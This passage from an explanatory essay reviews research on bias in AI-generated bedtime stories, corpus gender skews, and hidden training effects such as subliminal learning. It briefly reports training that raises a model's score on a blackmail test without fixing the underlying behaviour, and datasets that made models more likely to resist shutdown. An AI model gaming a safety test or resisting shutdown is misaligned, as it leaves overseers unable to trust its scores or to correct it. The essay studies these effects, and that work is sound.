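Other researchers study the stories that finished models produce instead of the training data. *Biased Tales* (Rooein, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) examines 5,531 bedtime stories that three models wrote from prompts such as "I am a father. Write a bedtime story for my son." The prompts varied the child's gender and the parent's role, nationality, ethnicity and religion. Two people listed the protagonist's attributes in 1,000 of the stories, and GPT-4o did the rest.

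Girls had 55% more appearance-related attributes than boys. The attributes most typical of girls included "gentle" and "loving", and those of boys included "adventurous" and "brave". When the parent was Middle Eastern, 76% of the stories took place in a desert. Stories for non-Western children focused more on heritage, tradition and family. The average toxicity score from Perspective API was only 0.06 out of 1, so a developer who relied on that classifier would have found nothing wrong.

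Not all of these differences are prejudices. Nearly every story for a Tajik family has a mountain setting, and Tajikistan is very mountainous. Some of the figures also need checking. In the breakdown of settings, the rows for Christian, Hindu and Muslim families are identical to those for parents, fathers and mothers, which is almost certainly a mistake.

Rettberg and Wigers (2025), in *AI-generated stories favour stability over change*, looked at plot. They asked OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini for 50 stories for each of 236 countries, with prompts such as "Write a 1500 word potential Norwegian story". They counted words across the 11,800 stories and closely read those from a few countries. The stories have plenty of local detail, such as fjords in Norway and olive trees in Palestine, but most have the same plot. Someone lives in or returns to a small town or village, finds that people have lost touch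 with their traditions, and brings the community together, often with a festival. The stories have almost no romance, and real conflicts appear only in softened form.

This is a narrative bias that no single story could reveal. A Ghanaian story about reviving traditional dances is charming by itself, but when the model writes the same story for nearly every country, it erases real differences in what people tell stories about. Rettberg and Wigers found nothing new after reading about ten stories from a country. Ten stories are enough to recognise a dominant plot but not to rule out others, since a plot used in a quarter of a country's stories would still have about a 6% chance of being absent from the first ten.

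In *Investigating Gender Bias in LLM-Generated Stories via Psychological Stereotypes*, Masoudian, Escobedo and colleagues (2025) collected 148,082 children's stories from five models and counted names and other words that indicate gender. When the prompt asked only for a simple story, about 73% of these words in gpt-4o-mini's stories were male. Asking for a stereotypically feminine trait, such as empathy, raised the share of female words, and asking for a stereotypically masculine one raised the share of male words further. But in Rettberg and Wigers's American stories, from the same model, the typical protagonist is a woman who leaves the big city for her home town. The two studies measured different things, but they suggest that a model's default gender depends on the kind of story the prompt calls for.

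*Once Upon a Bias* has the most careful design of these audits. Its prompts came in pairs that differed only in whether the listener was a daughter or a son. Sixteen models were asked to write five stories for each combination of listener, country and narrator, and 62,873 of the 67,200 requested stories were usable. Stories for sons had 8.5% more words about agency and 6.7% fewer about communion, meaning warmth and connection with others. They also had 19% more words about assertiveness and 14% fewer about sociability. In all 15 models with enough usable stories, the balance between agency and communion shifted toward agency in stories for sons, and the shift was largest in Claude Sonnet 4.6.

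In a story of 150 words, a son would hear about 5.2 agency words and a daughter about 4.8, a difference no parent would notice. It is also unclear how well the word counts reflect the stories. When three people compared 50 pairs of stories, their judgements of communion matched the counts fairly well, with a correlation of 0.67, but the correlations for agency (0.25) and ability (0.04) were not distinguishable from zero. The software counted words about any character, so a brave dragon could have raised the agency count of a story about a timid boy.

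### Why outputs don't reveal their source

It is tempting to blame the 55% gap in Biased Tales on children's books that describe girls' hair. They may well be responsible, but the gap is also compatible with other explanations:

- In post-training, people may have preferred sweet, decorative stories for girls, and the developer may have rewarded the model for writing them.
- The settings used to generate text may have exaggerated a small difference. DeLucia and colleagues found that one such setting changed how much violence and cursing their stories contained.
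- The prompt may have invited the difference, because a parent who mentions a daughter seems to be asking for a story that fits one.

Rettberg and Wigers face the same difficulty with their small-town plot. They mention self-published novels and the scripts of Hallmark films, which are sentimental American television dramas, as possible influences. But OpenAI doesn't disclose gpt-4o-mini's training data. Post-training could also be the cause, since it teaches models to refuse material involving harassment, extremism and other subjects that give many novels their conflict. In that case, the model could still write stories about festivals even if a developer removed every sentimental script from the corpus.

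*Once Upon a Bias* likewise warns that its paired prompts can't separate the effects of training data, post-training and generation settings. Its researchers could easily tell from the internal numbers of one small model, Llama 3.2 3B, whether the listener was a daughter or a son. But when they swapped those numbers between paired prompts, the rates of agency and communion words changed no more than after a random disturbance of the same size. So finding the information inside a model doesn't show that it shapes the story.

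Researchers with access to the different stages of an open model can narrow down the source. If the base model already gives girls more attributes to do with appearance, post-training can't be the only cause. If the gap appears only after post-training, the pretraining corpus is a less likely cause, though it may have supplied an association that post-training brought out. Another approach is data attribution, which estimates how much individual training texts contributed to an output. Tice and colleagues note that researchers have begun to use it to connect misaligned behaviour with specific training examples, and list it among the next steps for their own work.

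The most direct test would combine the methods in this section by changing who steals in a known share of the stories in a fiction corpus, training a model on each version, and tallying who steals in the stories the models write. None of the experiments above does this. Trhlik and colleagues changed the corpus but scored sentence pairs, while Tice and colleagues scored choices between two actions. Birhane and colleagues compared two LAION image models whose training datasets differed in more than one respect.

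### Auditing outputs instead

If it is hard to connect stories in the data with stories from the model, a developer might reasonably audit only the outputs. An output audit measures what readers will see, including anything post-training has fixed or made worse, and outsiders can do it even with a closed model. It also removes the problem of rare characters, because an auditor can generate as many stories about homeless people as needed, and as many more in which the only difference is that the character has a home.

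But an output audit covers only the prompts that somebody thought of, and gpt-4o-mini's changing protagonists show how much can depend on them.

Developers could also improve a model's test score without fixing the wider bias. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on scenarios that closely resembled their blackmail test. The model then did better on that test but not on broader measures of behaviour, and they warn that such training makes remaining problems harder to detect. Similarly, a developer could train a model to write equally brave heroes for sons and daughters and publish a perfect score, even though its stories for nieces and nephews were still biased.

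The two kinds of audit are easiest to combine in fine-tuning. For example, the developer of a bedtime story app can first read the fine-tuning stories and write down any suspicious patterns. The developer then has the original and fine-tuned models write stories from the same prompts, including some designed to test for those patterns. The models differ only in the fine-tuning, so any consistent difference between their stories must come from it.

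## Can texts that are harmless one by one teach a harmful association?

The developer of the bedtime story app can write down only the patterns visible in the stories. Halperin and Lukin advise reading every input critically, which similarly assumes that a harmful dataset contains harmful texts. This assumption fails in one ordinary way and in some strange ones.

### Harm in the proportions

A story about a nurse called Maria isn't biased just because Maria is a woman. But if nearly every nurse in a corpus is a woman, a model trained on it will learn to write nurses as women.

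*Characteristics of Harmful Text* (Rauh, Mellor and colleagues, 2022) calls such a pattern in a model's writing a distributional harm, as opposed to an instance harm such as a slur. Its example is "he was a doctor", which is harmless by itself but becomes part of a harmful pattern if a model keeps making doctors male when nothing in the context calls for it.

In an invented corpus of 10,000 stories, 200 have a nurse, and in 196 of those (98%) the nurse is a woman. Among real American registered nurses, 87.8% were women in 2024, according to Data USA, a website that compiles public statistics. The table shows how many male nurses a reader should expect to find.

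| Nurse stories read | Male nurses if the corpus matched the workforce | Male nurses in this corpus | Random stories needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 250 |
| 20 | 2.4 | 0.4 | 1,000 |
| 60 | 7.3 | 1.2 | 3,000 |
| 200 | 24.4 | 4 | 10,000 |

Five female nurses in a row are weak evidence of a lopsided corpus, because a corpus that matched the workforce, where 88% of nurses are women, would produce that run 52% of the time. If half of all nurses were men, the run would have only a 3% chance, and a reader could suspect a problem early. To tell a corpus where 98% of nurses are women from one where 88% are, with reasonable confidence, the reader needs about 60 nurse stories, which means reading about 3,000 random stories.

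The reader also has to keep a tally. If 30 people read 100 of those stories each, a typical reader comes across about two nurses and has no reason to mention either. A language model can keep this tally if its codebook includes each nurse's gender, and an association score for nurses and women would also reveal the pattern.

Since no single story is faulty, the developer could add 23 stories about male nurses rather than delete any, which would bring the share of women down to 88%. That may or may not be the right target, and someone choosing stories for children might prefer half.

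Deleting texts for other reasons can make the proportions worse. If two of the four stories about male nurses contain swearing and a filter removes them, the share of women rises to 99%. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022) cites earlier research in which reducing instance harms such as toxicity worsened distributional harms. It also describes how a chatbot could obey a rule against stereotypes by never saying that women make bad scientists, but still rarely mention a woman when asked about notable scientists.

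### Do models copy the proportions?

In *How Far Can Bias Go?* (2024), Thaler, Köksal and colleagues looked for this effect in an early version of OLMo, an open model family, and in its pretraining corpus, Dolma. For each of 220 occupations, they sampled 100,000 documents and counted the gendered words in sentences that named the occupation. Only 28 occupations leaned female, and the most female was "homemaker", at 84.8%.

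The base model's own texts closely followed the gender imbalances in the corpus and exaggerated them. On average, an occupation's gender split was 75 to 25 in the corpus and 85 to 15 in the model's texts, whichever gender was more common. Some of this increase may come from the method. Thaler and colleagues discarded any machine-written text that mentioned both genders, which could make the remaining texts look more one-sided.

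Proportions predict the effects of post-training much less well. In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) asked OLMo 3 for short narratives about workers in 15 occupations without specifying the workers' gender. They tested the base model and the model after each stage of post-training. The first stage, fine-tuning on example conversations, multiplied the odds of a female character by 2.31. If a worker had an even chance of being a woman in the base model's stories, that chance would rise to about 70% after this stage.

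The fine-tuning data doesn't explain this. Words for women were only 7.7% more common in it than words for men, and where it mentioned the 15 occupations, the worker was usually male. An auditor who had counted those mentions might well have predicted a shift towards men. The stereotypes also remained after the shift, with nurses and secretaries still mostly women and carpenters still mostly men.

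The two studies therefore support different conclusions about pretraining and post-training. Gadhia and colleagues did not count genders in OLMo 3's pretraining corpus, so their result does not show how closely the base model copied it. *StereoTales* (2026) tested 23 models from ten developers and found that a quarter of the harmful associations it identified appear in at least half of the models. Either similar web text or similar post-training could explain this overlap.

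### Old bird names

Counting can reveal skewed proportions, but it would not have helped much with the side effect that Betley and colleagues reported in December 2025, which had little to do with the subject of the training data. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) describes their experiment. Each training example asks for a species of bird, and each answer is one of 208 names from Audubon's *Birds of America* (1838) that have since gone out of use. After fine-tuning on these answers, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 behaved like someone from the nineteenth century on subjects other than birds, too.

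Owain Evans, one of the researchers, gave examples in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast about AI. When asked for a recent invention, the model might name the electric telegraph. It sometimes wrote in a period style and expressed dated beliefs about gender. The team discovered this behaviour by accident.

Nobody has a full explanation, but the account that Marks and colleagues favour, in which models play characters, suggests one. These answers could come from a person from the 1830s or from a modern person who happens to use only obsolete bird names. If the pretraining corpus has a thousand speakers of the first kind for every one of the second, the odds start at a thousand to one in favour of the first. The bird names fit both equally well, so they leave the odds unchanged, and the model takes on other traits of a speaker from the 1830s too.

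Clarke and colleagues note that the effect was much weaker in open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, and Evans called it "not a fully reliable effect". Still, it gives a developer some reason for caution about old fiction. If someone who wanted a period voice removed every demeaning passage about housemaids from a set of Victorian nursery tales and fine-tuned a model on the rest, the model might still adopt Victorian attitudes to housemaids. This is only an analogy, but testing it before release would take little effort.

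An ornithologist would notice immediately that the bird names were old, but predicting how they will change a model is hard. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) tested how well experts can make such predictions in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*. They showed machine learning researchers small datasets that had changed a model's behaviour in unexpected ways, and asked them to choose the change from eight options, including resisting shutdown and sounding like the nineteenth century. After excluding people who failed an attention check, they had 168 predictions from 21 researchers.

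Many of the datasets had caused several of the eight changes, so a random guess would have been right half the time. The researchers were right 63% of the time and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 86%. However, 67% of the datasets had made the trained model more likely to resist shutdown, so always giving that answer would have beaten the researchers. GPT-5.6 Sol often gave it. A stricter rule counted only the one change that each dataset had been chosen for. Under that rule, a random guess would have been right 12.5% of the time, the researchers were right 21% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 57%.

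These datasets came from a collection of surprising cases, so side effects are presumably easier to predict, or absent, in most ordinary data. The researchers also spent a median of only 2.6 minutes on each dataset, and in about two thirds of cases looked at just ten of its 150 or so examples. A closer reader might do better, but would still be guessing what the model would learn. When the developer of the bedtime story app compares the fine-tuned model with the original, the prompts should therefore cover more than bedtime, including what year it is and what jobs women do.

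### Preferences carried by numbers

With the bird names, people can at least see the connection once they know the result. In subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues first reported in July 2025, there seems to be no connection in meaning to see. The basic experiment has five steps:

1. Researchers instruct a model, called the teacher, to love owls.
2. They have the teacher continue about 10,000 lists of numbers.
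3. Software discards any answer that contains something other than numbers, along with numbers that might have a relevant association.
4. The researchers fine-tune a second model, the student, on the remaining lists. The student never receives the instruction about owls.
5. They ask the student for its favourite animal.

According to 80,000 Hours, the student showed the teacher's preference for owls about 60% of the time.

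The effect was far stronger when the teacher and student came from the same base model. Evans, who also worked on this study, takes this as evidence that the numbers are not a code for owls. If they were, one of Meta's Llama models should be able to learn the preference from a GPT model's lists, since both were trained on much the same web text. But the preference did not pass between such different models.

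A toy example shows how related models could share a preference this way. Suppose a model has two adjustable numbers, *a* and *b*, both starting at 0. Its taste for owls is *a*, and its habits in continuing lists depend on *a* + *b*. Making the teacher love owls raises *a* to 1, which also raises *a* + *b* to 1. The student then trains only to match the teacher's lists, so it needs *a* + *b* = 1. Ordinary training adjusts both numbers equally and arrives at

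*a* = 0.5, *b* = 0.5

The student has picked up half of the teacher's preference for owls by training only on lists. In an unrelated model, the preference might depend on a third number, which this training would leave at 0. Real networks have billions of adjustable numbers, and researchers can't yet say which ones link owls to lists.

Later work found the effect fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with several animals, mostly on Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba. They used LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that leaves the original model fixed and trains a small addition to it. In their best result with Qwen's standard opening instructions, the share of answers that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4%. When they tested the same student without those instructions, the share was only 12.9%. A preference for dolphins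 did not transfer at all, and neither did any preference they tried in Llama 3.1. The effect also disappeared when they fine-tuned the whole model.

Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is a by-product of LoRA. That may be too strong, because Evans says his team also produced the effect in tiny networks that recognise handwriting, where LoRA is an unlikely explanation. The results with GPT models can't show whether the effect requires LoRA, since OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works. But Nief and colleagues' experiments do show that the effect depends heavily on details that a developer may change for unrelated reasons.

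### Why this matters more for synthetic stories

People don't share a base model with the models trained on their writing. A novelist's contempt for builders can reach a model only through the novel's content and style, and a careful reader has a chance of noticing it in both. Synthetic text is different because developers often train a model on the output of a closely related one. In distillation, for example, a smaller model learns to imitate a larger one. A developer might also have a model write thousands of fair-minded stories and then fine-tune the same model on them, which comes close to the conditions in the owl experiment.

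Subliminal learning is therefore a reason to record which model wrote each synthetic story, and to test that model for bias as well as read its stories. Having an unrelated model write the stories should reduce the risk but won't remove it. Evans describes work at Google DeepMind on two Gemini models that were trained separately. One tended to deny that the year was 2026, and the other picked up the habit from the first model's output even after researchers had filtered out examples of it. He suspects that subtle associations in the text caused this, and if so, a reader might be able to spot some of them. Cho, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data* that harmless-looking synthetic fiction can carry a social stereotype into a model.

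### What an inspection can certify

An auditor who reads 3,000 random stories and finds no thieving cleaners can reasonably say that fewer than one story in a thousand has one. But a model trained on the stories may still treat cleaners unfairly, because its behaviour also depends on things that no story contains, such as what it learned in earlier training.

Halperin and Lukin relied on the principle of "garbage in, garbage out". The bird names, and the number lists that can transmit a fondness for owls, show that clean data does not guarantee clean output, but they are not evidence against the principle itself. *The Lazy Workman* still expresses contempt for builders, and Trhlik and colleagues' small models still became less biased when toxic sentences were removed from their corpus.

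The stranger cases also came from very uniform data, in which every example was a request for a bird or a list of numbers. A varied collection of fiction may be less likely to push a model in one direction, though these experiments didn't test that. For most story collections, skewed proportions are the more likely problem, and readers can find them by recording who the characters are as well as what is wrong with each story. A harmful pattern is a good reason to change the data, but the model is still worth testing if readers don't find one.
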